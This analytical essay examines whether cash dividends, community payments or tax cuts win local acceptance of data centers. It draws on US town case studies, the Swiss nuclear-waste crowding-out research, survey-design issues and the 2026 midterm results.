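In Trenton, Ohio, the developer Prologis raised its payroll commitment because residents and city leaders complained that it was too low. The council then approved a 15-year tax abatement, and Prologis agreed to pay $1 million to two school systems, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). With the abatement, the city gave up tax revenue that could have paid for services or a dividend.

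Some intended recipients refused the money. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a planned data center. County Commissioner Steve Talburt also declined an offer of extra money for schools or infrastructure. Hoplamazian counts the Osage case among offers that "backfired". But the concerns led to the refusal, and it is unclear whether the offer left more people opposed or simply failed.

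### Counties that used the revenue to cut taxes

Effingham County, Georgia, has a plan similar to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's county model, but with a tax cut instead of checks. In September 2026, its commissioners approved a property tax cut that should lower the average household's bill by about 40%, according to an article by the property tax company Ownwell, published by Boston 25 News. The cut depends on a planned $20 billion OpenAI data center, which will pay only half the usual property tax for 15 years.

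A 40% tax cut is a large and visible benefit for homeowners, but nobody seems to have measured whether opposition fell. A favorable poll now would have limited value, because residents are getting the benefit before they live with the data center. Their views could change once it opens, or if OpenAI cancels it and the county has to raise taxes again. Renters will benefit only if landlords pass on the savings.

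Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about 250 data centers, cut its property tax rate from $1.145 to $0.805 per $100 of assessed value between 2016 and 2026, according to *Data Centers Can Fund a City's Future* (Tuohey, 2026). The yearly bill on a house assessed at $600,000 in both years would have fallen from $6,870 to $4,830.

However, home values in counties with at least ten data centers rose by about 95% over the past decade, PhillyVoice reported. If Loudoun's rose that much, a typical tax bill went up by about 37% even though the rate fell by 30%, and a family could easily notice only the higher bill.

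Without data centers, the typical Loudoun homeowner would have to pay about $5,800 more a year, or 91%, for the same services, according to an analysis for the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a regional industry group. That is within the $4,500 to $8,900 per household that the institute thinks a rural county could pay.

Loudoun's homeowners already receive roughly the value of a dividend through lower taxes. The county is still ending "by-right" approvals, which let a developer build without a public hearing if the project meets the zoning rules. This suggests that tax relief hasn't made new data centers popular, but it doesn't show that the relief increased opposition. Residents may value the first 200 data centers and still not want more.

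Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute could fairly argue that Loudoun supports the case for checks, since families there may not have noticed their lower bills. The county's experience counts more against the idea that local revenue is enough to win residents over, however they receive it.

Quincy, Washington, a farming town of 8,500 people, has gained even more relative to its size. About 30 data centers pay an estimated 57% of the city's property taxes, and the revenue has helped pay for a high school, a hospital and a library. The poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2012 to 6.2% in 2024, though other things may have contributed. Tuohey, who works for a free-market think tank, says Quincy succeeded partly because it didn't use tax breaks to attract Microsoft. Near Kansas City, where Meta's incentives could reach $8.2 billion over 37 years, a school district that expected millions in tax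 payments has reported receiving only thousands.

In Ellendale, North Dakota, the tax base has more than tripled and residents are saving on their energy bills, Hoplamazian reported. But some rents have doubled, and there is a constant hum at the edge of town. The mayor thinks the gains outweigh the worries.

### What separates approval from rejection

The table compares the main cases.

| Place | Money and recipients | Timing | Latest result |
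|---|---|---|---|
| Hazle Township | $10,000 once per household, plus $120 million for the township and local projects | Seven months after the township rejected the project | Appeal pending |
| De Soto | About $1,000 a year in credits for ten years | Early in planning | Still a proposal |
| Frederick County | $110 million, largely for public facilities | 13 days before rejection | Rejected |
| Olyphant | $101 million for the borough | After the developer sued | Council approved the deal 5-2 |
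| Saline Township | A few million dollars for local needs | After the developer sued | Under construction |
| Salem Township | $1.4 billion for landowners, $43 million for the community | Before the final zoning vote | Zoning approved 2-0 |
| Effingham County | Tax cut of about 40% for the average household | Before the data center opens | Data center planned |
| Loudoun County | Tax rate about 30% lower over ten years | As the industry grew | County ending by-right approvals |

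Among these cases, public money has a better record than household cash at getting projects approved. One reason could be that the officials who vote on a project also get to spend the public money. A borough council can use $5 million a year to balance its budget, but a household check helps council members only if it makes voters less angry. There are very few cases, though, and a large public package failed in Frederick County.

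The developer's legal position explains these outcomes better than the amount of money offered. NorthPoint offered Hazle $165 million after losing in court, and the township hasn't settled. ERCOR offered Olyphant much less while its lawsuit was still open, and the council settled. Saline Township also settled after a developer sued. In Olyphant and Saline, the payments may have made a settlement easier for officials to defend without being the main reason for it.

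It is impossible to tell from these cases whether offering money early prevents opposition. The offers in Hazle, Olyphant and Osage County all came after people had organized against the projects, when money was likely to look like an attempt to quiet them. Quincy and Loudoun began receiving revenue much earlier, but they also welcomed data centers when few Americans had an opinion about them, so the industry may simply have faced less opposition then.

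Residents in Hazle, Olyphant, Saline Township and Salem did not vote on the project and the payment together. Officials could also face legal trouble for presenting a deal that way. Hoplamazian reports that anti-bribery laws make it difficult for local governments to accept benefits explicitly in return for approval. Governments can negotiate binding benefits, such as better emergency services, that are tied to a project's likely harm, but a developer's informal donation may not be enforceable.

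### Why the reported cases can mislead

News outlets are more likely to cover public fights than quiet deals. Suppose developers make 100 offers and 30 lead to a public fight. If reporters cover 80% of the fights and 10% of the 70 quiet deals, the public hears about 24 fights and seven quiet deals. Conflict then appears in 77% of the reported cases but only 30% of all offers. Developers, mayors and trade publications have an interest in promoting the successes, but that doesn't necessarily cancel out the bias.

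Developers also tend to offer the most money where they are already in trouble. For example, a payment might raise a strongly opposed project's chance of approval from 20% to 30%, while a project facing little opposition has a 90% chance and needs no payment. If developers paid only where opposition was strong, 30% of the paid projects would be approved, compared with 90% of the others, and the payments would look harmful even though they helped. NorthPoint's offer fits this pattern, since it came after the township and a judge had both ruled against the company.

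A blocked project doesn't show that most residents refused the money. The 200 people at Hazle's meeting in November 2025 were about 2% of its population, and they had no $10,000 offer to refuse. Even if 60% of households had decided in July that they wanted the grant, the court ruling and the moratorium would still have been obstacles. Nor does approval show that most residents agreed, since Olyphant's deal needed the votes of only four of its seven council members.

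## Why people refuse money for an unwanted facility

The outcomes in Hazle Township, Olyphant and the other local disputes don't explain why an individual resident refuses money. Someone who told Heatmap that no amount would be enough may have expected the offer to be too low, doubted that it would be honored, or been unwilling to consent in exchange for money. A developer could offer more to address the low expectations or pay in advance to address the doubt, but neither will help if the person won't exchange consent for money.

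### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should happen when an offer changes.

| Explanation | The sum rises | The payment changes form | Residents get a binding vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is too low | Acceptance rises steadily | Little change if the new form is worth as much | Little change, though residents can bargain for more |
| Consent is not for sale | Little change, or a fall | Repairing harm or funding a public good may do better than cash | Acceptance rises among people who object to having no say |
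| The offer is not believed | Little change if bigger promises seem less credible | Money paid up front does better than a promise | Acceptance rises only if the vote makes the terms enforceable |

The price explanation fits the people who named a sum, but it fits less well for those who refused, because they could have written any figure up to $999,999. That would buy a house elsewhere in most of the country.

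Disbelief has a similar problem as an explanation. To someone who doubts that a developer will pay, a promise is worth roughly the promised sum times the chance of being paid. Someone who wants $10,000 and sees a 10% chance of payment should therefore ask for a promise of $100,000, an answer respondents could also give. Disbelief leads to refusal at any price only if the person thinks the chance of payment is close to zero or falls as the promised sum grows.

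Taken literally, "no amount" suggests that no payment would win these respondents' consent. But few people reason this carefully in a survey, and some may have chosen that answer because it was the quickest way to express dislike.

### The Swiss nuclear waste study

The best-known evidence that money can reduce acceptance comes from Switzerland. In 1993, one candidate site for a radioactive waste repository was near the village of Wolfenschiessen. Shortly before a vote on the repository, the economists Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They first asked whether people would accept the repository, without mentioning money, and 50.8% said yes.

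They then asked the same people the question again, this time telling them to imagine that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident of the host community. Each person heard one of three offers: $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person per year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, from about 155 people to about 75.

The size of the offer made no real difference. When interviewers offered people who had refused more, up to $8,700 a year, only one changed their answer. A second survey, of 206 people in other possible host communities, found a smaller fall in acceptance, from 41.0% to 27.4% (Solving for Pattern, *Crowding-out*, 2013).

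Support fell in the study even though the payments offered were yearly, which bears on Sam Lyman's complaint that Heatmap asked only about a single check. A Swiss couple offered the middle sum would have received $8,700 a year in 1993 dollars. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is close to the top of the range the Bitcoin Policy Institute has proposed for a rural household.

### How an offer can lower acceptance

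Economists had long expected payment to add to people's other reasons for doing something. In 1970 Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors instead weakened their sense of civic duty. According to Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed in their replies that payment and altruism add up. The Swiss result supported Titmuss.

This effect is called "crowding out". Many of the Swiss who said yes at first presumably thought that the waste had to go somewhere and that their community should do its part. The offer of money turned a civic question into a commercial one, and the repository looked much less attractive as a commercial deal.

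A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a person accepts a facility when

*M* + *y* > *C*

where *C* is the harm the person expects, *y* is the payment and *M* is the strength of the person's other reasons to agree, all in dollars a year. Someone with *C* = $8,000 and *M* = $10,000 accepts for nothing. If an offer of $4,350 cuts *M* to $2,000, the total is only $6,350 and the person refuses. A payment of $6,525 would raise the total to $8,525, and the person would accept again.

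In the model, then, a large enough payment can outweigh the damage that the offer itself does. Experiments with unpaid tasks have found roughly this pattern, in which small rewards reduce people's effort and substantial ones do not. Frey and Jegen reviewed the evidence and concluded that crowding out can outweigh the ordinary effect of a higher price in specific cases. The Swiss survey is an extreme case because even the highest offers did not win people back.

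### Doubts about the Swiss result

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee had no comparison group that was asked twice without an offer of money. Some people may have changed their answer because the interviewer asked again. Others may have said yes at first to seem public-spirited to the interviewer, then found it easier to say no when the second question offered money. In that case, the first figure overstated support, and the real drop was smaller than 26 points.

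The offer could also have frightened residents who had thought the site was safe, by making them wonder why parliament would pay thousands of dollars a year. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, few respondents said they took generous compensation as a sign of greater danger. Their answers are evidence against this explanation, though people don't always know why they changed their minds. Holding out for more money is a less likely explanation, since almost nobody accepted the higher offer.

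Real votes also differed from the survey. Wolfenschiessen later voted for the repository, with compensation expected for the community, but voters across the wider canton of Nidwalden narrowly rejected it in 1995. The payment would have gone to the community instead of to each resident, which may have made it easier to accept.

South Korea is an even stronger counterexample. In 2005 its government offered about 300 billion won, then roughly $300 million, to the area that would host a repository for low- and medium-level waste. Four areas held referendums on the same day, and all voted yes. Gyeongju won with 89.5% in favor. Two years earlier, the head of Buan County had volunteered the county without a local vote, and the plan collapsed after violent protests. By 2005 the government had also dropped the most dangerous waste from the plan, and the areas were competing with each other, so the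 money alone doesn't explain the result. But residents who were offered both a large payment and a binding vote did not treat the money as an insult.

### What later and related studies found

Other studies of compensation have found widely varying results. In *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther and colleagues (1990) found that offering Nevadans tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year for 20 years neither significantly increased nor significantly reduced support for the repository.

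Studies of wind farms tend to find weaker objections and lower demands for compensation. In *Green vs. Green* (2008), Groothuis, Groothuis and Whitehead estimated that households in a mountain county in North Carolina would need about $23 a year to accept wind turbines in their view. This is an ordinary response to price, unlike the collapse in support in Switzerland. People don't dread wind turbines as they do nuclear waste, and those who wanted clean energy asked for less money.

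Denmark required wind developers to pay nearby owners for lost property value and to offer local people shares in the project. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020), in *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines*, found that these schemes did little to increase acceptance and that some residents saw them as bribery. These residents were suspicious even though the law required the payments and some covered measured losses, which removes much of what makes a payment look like a bribe.

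Crowding out also seems to depend on whether people expect a price. Perino, Panzone and Swanson cite a study by Landry and colleagues that looked for the effect in real labor markets and did not find it. They also note that prices of ordinary goods change all the time, so a small change gives shoppers no reason to rethink their motives. Offers of money for living beside a data center are still unusual, but if they become routine, people may start to haggle over them as they do over land.

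### Why data centers leave less to crowd out

An offer of money can lower acceptance only among people who would have accepted the facility without it. They made up half the sample in the first Swiss survey, but in August 2026 only 15% of American voters supported a nearby data center. If the offer put off all of these supporters, support would fall by 15 points, compared with the 26-point fall in Switzerland. Undecided voters could also turn against a project, but they were only another 10%.

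The civic motive may also be weaker for data centers. Swiss residents could see storing their own country's waste as a national duty. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a survey by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute in which Americans thought data centers would benefit the country almost as much as nuclear power plants would. But when the Rainey Center asked about priorities, 48% put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas as a result, and only 28% wanted to make building in the United States easier. A payment can do little to reduce civic goodwill among people who see a national benefit but feel no duty to host the facility.

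This makes a fall in acceptance as large as the Swiss one unlikely, whatever people think of the payments. An offer could still backfire in other ways, such as by making mild opponents angry enough to attend a meeting, and a yes-or-no question about acceptance wouldn't measure that.

### Why asking for a price produces refusals and huge sums

Heatmap's question is a type that economists have used for decades to value things without a market, such as clean air or a quiet street. Economists can ask what people would pay to get something, or the least they would take to put up with losing it, which is called willingness to accept. Willingness to accept is usually much higher and includes some enormous figures, because income limits what people would pay but nothing limits the amount they can ask for.

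Respondents also have no reason to name their true minimum, because they lose nothing by asking for too much in a survey. In a real negotiation, someone who asked for $1 million could lose a deal that would have been worth taking at $15,000.

The University of Virginia survey let people enter any number. About 200 of the answers in the National Security Institute's chart are $1 million, so many people seem to choose that figure even without a limit that suggests it. *Data Center Public Sentiment* reports that 323 people asked for more than $1 million. Those who wanted over $1 billion were almost certainly refusing, joking or making a point.

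Economists call a refusal a "protest answer" when the respondent objects to the question or the deal rather than the size of the sum. An answer of $0 can also be a protest, because it may mean either "I'd accept for free" or "I won't take your money". Researchers usually tell the two apart by asking a follow-up question about the respondent's reason. Possible answers include "I don't believe I would get the money", "it would be wrong to take it" and "nothing could make up for the harm".

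Researchers often remove protest answers before they calculate an average. That is reasonable when there are only a few, but it would be misleading here because 52% of voters refused. Removing them would double the share who appear willing to take $10,000.

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say in a survey and what they do when the offer is real. Bishop and Heberlein measured it in *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods* (1979), using permits to hunt geese in Wisconsin. They sent some hunters real checks, which the hunters could cash only by giving up their permits, and asked others what they would accept. The hypothetical answers implied an average value of $101 per permit, about 60% more than the $63 implied by the real offers.

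People may therefore ask for too much when no money is at stake, and some who refuse in a survey would presumably take a real check. With data centers, people could also ask for too little. Unlike goose hunters, who know what a day's hunting is like, most Americans have never lived near a data center and may set a price before they understand the noise. Experience doesn't necessarily make people more willing. Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that northern Virginia residents who have lived with data centers for years are resisting new ones.

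In 1993, a US government panel led by Arrow and Solow advised researchers to name a price and ask for a yes-or-no vote, because people make that kind of choice in ordinary life and rarely have to invent a price for a public good. The panel also preferred asking what people would pay rather than what they would accept, since the resulting estimates are more conservative. Asking what people would pay wouldn't work well for a data center, because neighbors can fairly say that they shouldn't have to pay to keep what they already have. But Heatmap could have asked separate groups yes-or-no questions about $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000.

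### Values people will not trade

Some refusals are sincere. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Baron and Spranca described values that people say they won't trade for any benefit, however large. Human life and the survival of species are common examples. People who hold such a value often care little about quantity, so destroying a small area of forest seems nearly as wrong to them as destroying a large one. For the same reason, a larger payment doesn't make the trade more acceptable.

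Even considering the trade can seem wrong. Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, had people judge a hospital administrator choosing between saving a child's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought less of an administrator who chose the child after long thought than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two children, they approved of taking time. A resident who feels this way about a data center may choose "no amount" immediately, because hesitating would suggest there is a price.

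In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent conflict* (2007), Ginges and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to judge possible peace deals, with different versions going to randomly chosen groups. Among people who treated the disputed issue as sacred, adding a material benefit such as money increased anger and support for violence. Adding a symbolic concession by the other side, such as an apology or giving up something it held sacred, reduced both. Random assignment makes this better evidence of a backfire than the Swiss survey, although peace deals are very different from zoning.

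Some people talk about data centers in terms of loyalty and integrity, even though few probably regard a field on the edge of town as sacred. One man in Osage County, Oklahoma, said of Google's offers that "Osage County is not going to sell out" (Spotlight PA, 2026). Someone who believes that AI threatens children's futures could also see taking the money as selling out.

People with protected values say they would never make a trade, but they will often admit exceptions when a researcher asks them to think of one, or when the chance of harm is tiny. The Virginia survey suggests that many refusals of data centers aren't absolute either, because a majority of respondents named an affordable price when given the chance. Some of the refusals in Heatmap's poll probably reflect real conviction, while others are probably due to the question format.

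### Whether people believe the offer

People can refuse money because they distrust the developer, even if they don't object to payment on principle. In the experiment Cole describes, the National Security Institute randomly assigned 809 adults to judge a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. It asked them whether the company behind the facility would break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead. Respondents rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse builders the least.

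The survey shows distrust of the people who would make an offer, but it didn't mention a payment, so it doesn't show that respondents would disbelieve a particular offer. Their willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town or city, and they expected the least local benefit from data centers. Data centers were also the only facility in the survey whose benefits they expected to grow with distance from home.

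Many people had not thought of a data center as an employer. A third of those who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, all favorably. Among those who judged a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those mentions were skeptical. About 200 people judged each facility, so that is only around six skeptics, too few to show that people disbelieve promises of jobs in particular.

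These results give some support to all three explanations. People expected little benefit, which suggests that a better deal could help, and their distrust means they would also have to believe the offer. But the institute also concluded that people were judging the whole AI industry, which no local payment can change.

### What recent experiments add

Research on public opinion about data centers "remains limited", according to *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts. It interprets existing polls as showing "conditional acceptance" shaped by costs and benefits. In one of those polls, from the Pew Research Center, 39% of Americans thought data centers harm the environment and 4% thought they help it. In another, a 2025 poll from Airedale by Modine, which sells cooling equipment for data centers, 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one.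 Most of the fall in support came after that poll. Neither result shows what people would accept in return for a benefit.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to report acceptance rates for the same data center with and without a cash offer. A University of Virginia study has come closest. In WVTF's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026), Maura Austin, a behavioral scientist at the university, said that among possible ways to win the public back, "direct payouts turned out the best," but they did not raise support to what she called "average". She also thought water-efficient cooling and less noise would probably not be enough to overcome the opposition.

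Austin was probably referring to the institute's four-condition experiment on types of investment. She gave no sums, ratings or margins, so the gain from payouts could have been one point or 20. If payouts did do best among several weak options, that counts against the idea that most people find cash more offensive than other benefits, and it weakens the case for limiting harm instead of paying. It also fits the price explanation, though the payments offered still didn't persuade most people.

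*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* describes a German experiment in which reminding people of "digital sovereignty", meaning national control over data and computing, increased support for more data centers only slightly. But support varied substantially with the details of the project. Germans seem to give more weight to what a data center would do than to the national case for it, which again leaves little civic duty for cash to crowd out.

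The form of a payment may matter even when its value doesn't change. Clarke and Fox found in *Perceptions of taxing and spending* that Americans strongly prefer government support as a tax credit to the same support as a check or cash, and see the credit as less costly. Their survey covered government programs, not company compensation, but it could help explain why the Virginia question, which described a tax rebate, produced more acceptance than Heatmap's question about cash. It also suggests that Digital Realty's credits in De Soto could be easier to accept than NorthPoint's grants, even though the credits are worth less.

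No good test has yet compared yearly payments for data centers with a single payment. *Data Center Public Sentiment* makes the comparison, but its 300 respondents were simulated by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and randomly assigned to a one-time or a yearly rebate. Their simulated opinions of data centers "very much missed the mark", so the simulated prices can't settle Lyman's objection either.

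### What Heatmap's question can and cannot show

Without a comparison group that heard the same proposal but no offer of money, Heatmap's payment question can show refusal but not crowding out.

Heatmap's August survey allows a rough comparison, since 15% of voters supported a nearby data center when no money was offered. If 52% refused any payment in October, then 48% would accept a data center at some price. Acceptance in Switzerland was lower with money than without it, but in the United States it looks much higher with money. The questions differ too much for a firm conclusion, because a person can accept a data center for $500,000 without supporting it, and no developer will pay that much. Still, nothing in the two surveys suggests that money made Americans less willing to accept one.

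The Virginia survey can't detect crowding out either, because the institute didn't ask supporters the price question. Crowding out would happen mainly among supporters, since some might accept a data center without payment but reject it if offered $5,000.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better survey would describe the same data center to everyone, at the same distance and with the same noise and water use, and end with a yes-or-no question about whether they would accept it. It would randomly vary four other things.

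The first thing to vary is the sum. One group would be told of no payment, and the others of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000 per household. Lower acceptance among those told of a payment than in the no-payment group would be evidence of crowding out. If acceptance rose steadily with the sum, that would support the price explanation. If it stayed the same, that would suggest that people are refusing for some other reason.

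Of the people offered money, half would be offered cash and half a local fund worth the same amount. Half would also be told that a bank already holds the money and must release it when construction starts, while the rest would have only the developer's promise. If the bank guarantee raised acceptance sharply, doubt that the money would arrive would be an important part of the problem. If many more people accepted the local fund than the cash, that would suggest people object to being paid personally.

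Finally, half of all respondents, including those offered nothing, would learn that residents will hold a binding vote. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, reports that direct votes in Switzerland tend to strengthen civic virtue, which he calls "crowding in". His evidence includes people's willingness to pay taxes, so it may not carry over to data centers. If it does, a vote should raise acceptance even when no money is offered. If people mainly resent being paid to give up their say, the vote should raise acceptance most among those offered cash.

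The survey would need more people than Heatmap's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people, where *p* is the acceptance rate. With *p* at 25% and *d* at 5 points, *n* is about 1,200, so four payment groups need 4,800 people. Comparing the halves with and without a vote could then detect a difference of about 3.5 points. Finding out whether a vote matters more when money is involved takes a much larger sample, roughly four times as large for an effect of the same size. Heatmap's 2,500 respondents would have been enough for one simple comparison, between no payment and $10,000.

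Two follow-up questions could address some of the problems in the Swiss study. A poll could ask respondents how harmful they expect the data center to be, which would show whether the offer itself had alarmed them, and how likely they think the money is to arrive. Randomly assigning respondents to hear the question either with or without the offer would remove the other main weakness, because nobody would hear it twice.

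The answers would still be hypothetical. A developer could test real offers by making them early in a random half of the towns it was considering and polling residents in all of them. With only 20 towns, though, one unusually angry council meeting could obscure the effect of the money, and a company that expected the offers to work would have little reason to withhold them from half its sites.

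## Whether the dividend proposal cost Republicans votes

Heatmap wrote under its article's headline that Trump's dividend "appears to have backfired". That could mean that the proposal failed to reduce opposition to data centers, increased it, or lost Republicans votes. The article mostly describes the first, which isn't a backfire. Holzman wrote that direct payments "did so little to move the American public".

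Republicans could have lost votes because Trump drew attention to an issue that hurt them, even if he didn't make data centers any less popular. Opposition to data centers could also have grown without affecting the Republican vote, if he put off only Democrats who would never have voted Republican.

### What voters decided on 3 November

Democrats won the House vote by 56% to 42%, the widest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

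On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Some of those wins came from voters rejecting measures in favor of data centers, so Talking Points Memo's description of the results as the approval of 40 measures limiting construction is slightly inaccurate. For example, a Nevada community rejected a proposal to open the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area to data centers, and a New Jersey community voted against an advisory question backing them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

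Many of the restrictions were also milder than a ban. Several apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, and others expire after a set period, such as 180 days. All 21 of Ohio's measures were local because a statewide proposal didn't qualify for the ballot.

Other counts differ, partly because they cover different contests. In Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, the restrictive side won 46 of 47 decided measures (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported two losses for that side instead of one, but it was published the day after the vote, when officials were still counting.

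The results confirm that data centers were unpopular in these places, but a vote to cap a site at 25 megawatts doesn't show what the voter thought of Trump's dividend. The places were also few and unusual. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted 265,967 votes on the measures, well under 1% of the votes cast nationally. Of those, 77% were for restriction, and many came from towns where residents had already organized against a project.

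### Whether opposition fell

If the dividend had made data centers much more popular, polls in October should have found less opposition than polls in the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Gallup's result from March, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reported CNBC's from October. The table lists both with three polls from earlier sections. Trump first spoke of a dividend on 29 September, between the polls in the third and fourth rows.

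| Poll | When | Opposed to a data center nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | 71% |
| Annenberg | June and July | 61% |
| Heatmap | August | 75% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October | 72% |
| CNBC | October | 63% |

The pollsters used different questions and samples, so the table can't show a change of a few points. It would probably show a collapse in opposition, but there is no sign of one. In the ABC poll, even most Republicans (58%) opposed a new data center where they live, according to The Western Journal.

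The ABC poll came out on the day of Trump's Truth Social post and the CNBC poll three days later, so most or all of the interviews must have come before it. Exit polls ran later, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported large majorities against a local data center nationally and in every Senate battleground.

The proposal didn't make data centers acceptable to most voters. It is harder to show that it had no effect, because opposition had been rising and might have been even higher in October without it. If 30% of voters heard about the dividend and one in 20 of them dropped their opposition, national opposition would fall by 1.5 points. A shift that small would be hard to detect when the two October polls differ by nine points.

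### Whether opposition rose

Almost all of the measured increase in opposition came before Trump mentioned a dividend. Annenberg found that opposition rose 12 points from February and March to the summer, The Inquirer reported. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) describes a survey of 10,548 adults that ended on 9 August. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in August, and from 24% to 42% among Republicans.

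No poll that asked the same question before and after the dividend appears to show a further rise. The best argument that there was one is indirect. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Desperate Plot to Stop Blue Wave Backfires Spectacularly* reports that 52% of voters in a mid-September NBC News poll said Trump's endorsement would make them less likely to support a congressional candidate. His backing might also make them less likely to support a payment, as Shaunna Thomas says it did for participants in her focus groups.

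However, the people most likely to react against Trump's endorsement already opposed data centers. In CNBC's poll, 80% of Democrats opposed a nearby facility and only 4% supported one, so few Democrats were left to turn against them. Support was higher among Republicans, at 24%, but they are the least likely to reject an idea because Trump backs it. Any increase in opposition would have had to come mainly from independents and the undecided. A small increase is possible, but there is no good evidence that it happened, and a large one seems unlikely.

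### Whether data centers hurt Republicans

The dividend could have lost Republicans votes only if data centers influenced how some people voted, and there is fair evidence that they did. In the August survey of 1,000 adults that Talking Points Memo describes, opponents of data centers favored the Democratic House candidate over the Republican by 48% to 25%.

That gap partly reflects the opponents' party makeup. In the survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center. If the three groups were the same size, Democrats would make up 39% of opponents and Republicans 27%. Opponents would then favor Democrats by 12 points even if Democrats and Republicans all voted with their party, independents split evenly, and data centers didn't affect anyone's vote.

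The researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. In effect, they compared people who were alike in those respects but disagreed about data centers, and opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats. The link therefore isn't just a result of opponents already being Democrats, but factors the researchers didn't control for could still explain it. For example, an independent who is angry about electricity prices might oppose data centers and vote Democratic for that reason. The cause could also run the other way, if people who had soured on Trump turned against data centers because he promotes them.

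The Economist's *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats* offers better evidence because it follows voters over time. Its analysts matched almost 150,000 respondents from its weekly YouGov survey with their nearest data center. To account for differences in who lives near these sites, they built a model that predicts how people would vote from their demographics. They found little difference until May. After that, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61% among people within 2 km of a data center, and from 53% to 55% across the country.

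The extra shift near data centers was therefore about 5 points. Around 17% of 2024 Trump voters within 2 km of a data center said they would now support a Democrat, compared with 6% elsewhere. Demographics miss some things about these places, such as local power prices or a strong Democratic campaign, but there is no obvious reason either would have started to matter in May.

Even if data centers caused the whole shift, it would have had little effect on the national vote, though it could still decide a close district. If 3% of voters live that close to a data center, an extra 5 points among them adds 0.15 points to the Democrats' national share.

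Republicans may have lost New Jersey's 2nd congressional district because of a data center. Jeff Van Drew, the Republican incumbent, won there by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026, after first supporting and then backing away from a data center being built for Nebius, according to The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*. The district therefore swung 20 points, compared with roughly 17 for the national House vote, which Republicans had won by about 3 points in 2024. The extra 3 points match Van Drew's losing margin, so it is plausible that the data center made the difference, but the $1.5 million that House Democrats' campaign arm spent there could also have done so.

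Other evidence is weak because it lacks a comparison group. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favorable to AI. But Republicans generally lean that way, so the figure means little without the share among those who kept their seats. Slade and colleagues counted 47 winning congressional candidates who had backed a federal moratorium, but their count leaves out the candidates who backed one and lost.

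Some evidence suggests that the proposal did not cost Republicans votes. Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributed this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Democrats may also have run those ads in districts that were harder for them to win. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted for Republican candidates.

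Polls also differed widely on how much the issue mattered to voters. Only 3% told NBC in October that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, but a majority in the exit polls called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be accurate, since a voter can care about data centers but care more about prices. Asking directly about one issue also tends to exaggerate its influence, as TrueDot's October experiment showed.

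The evidence suggests that data centers lost Republicans some votes, but none of it shows that the dividend proposal did. The August survey ended a month before Trump's remark, and the shift in The Economist's data began more than four months before it. Mother Jones (2026) dates The Economist's analysis to 12 October, so the analysis can't include any reaction to the 21 October post.

### The $5,000 promise

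Trump made a different cash offer in September, at the Republican convention in Dallas. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as Americans React to $5K ‘Bribe’* reported that he promised a $5,000 "dividend to every adult citizen" if Republicans kept both the House and the Senate. Unlike the data center dividend, this money would depend on the election result and come from the federal government, at a cost of about $1.35 trillion.

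Voters disliked the $5,000 promise. In an NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 11 and 15 September, 46% said they would be less likely to back a candidate who supported it, and 21% said more likely. The remaining third or so said it made no difference or weren't sure. A Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 63% of Americans disapproved, including four in ten Republicans.

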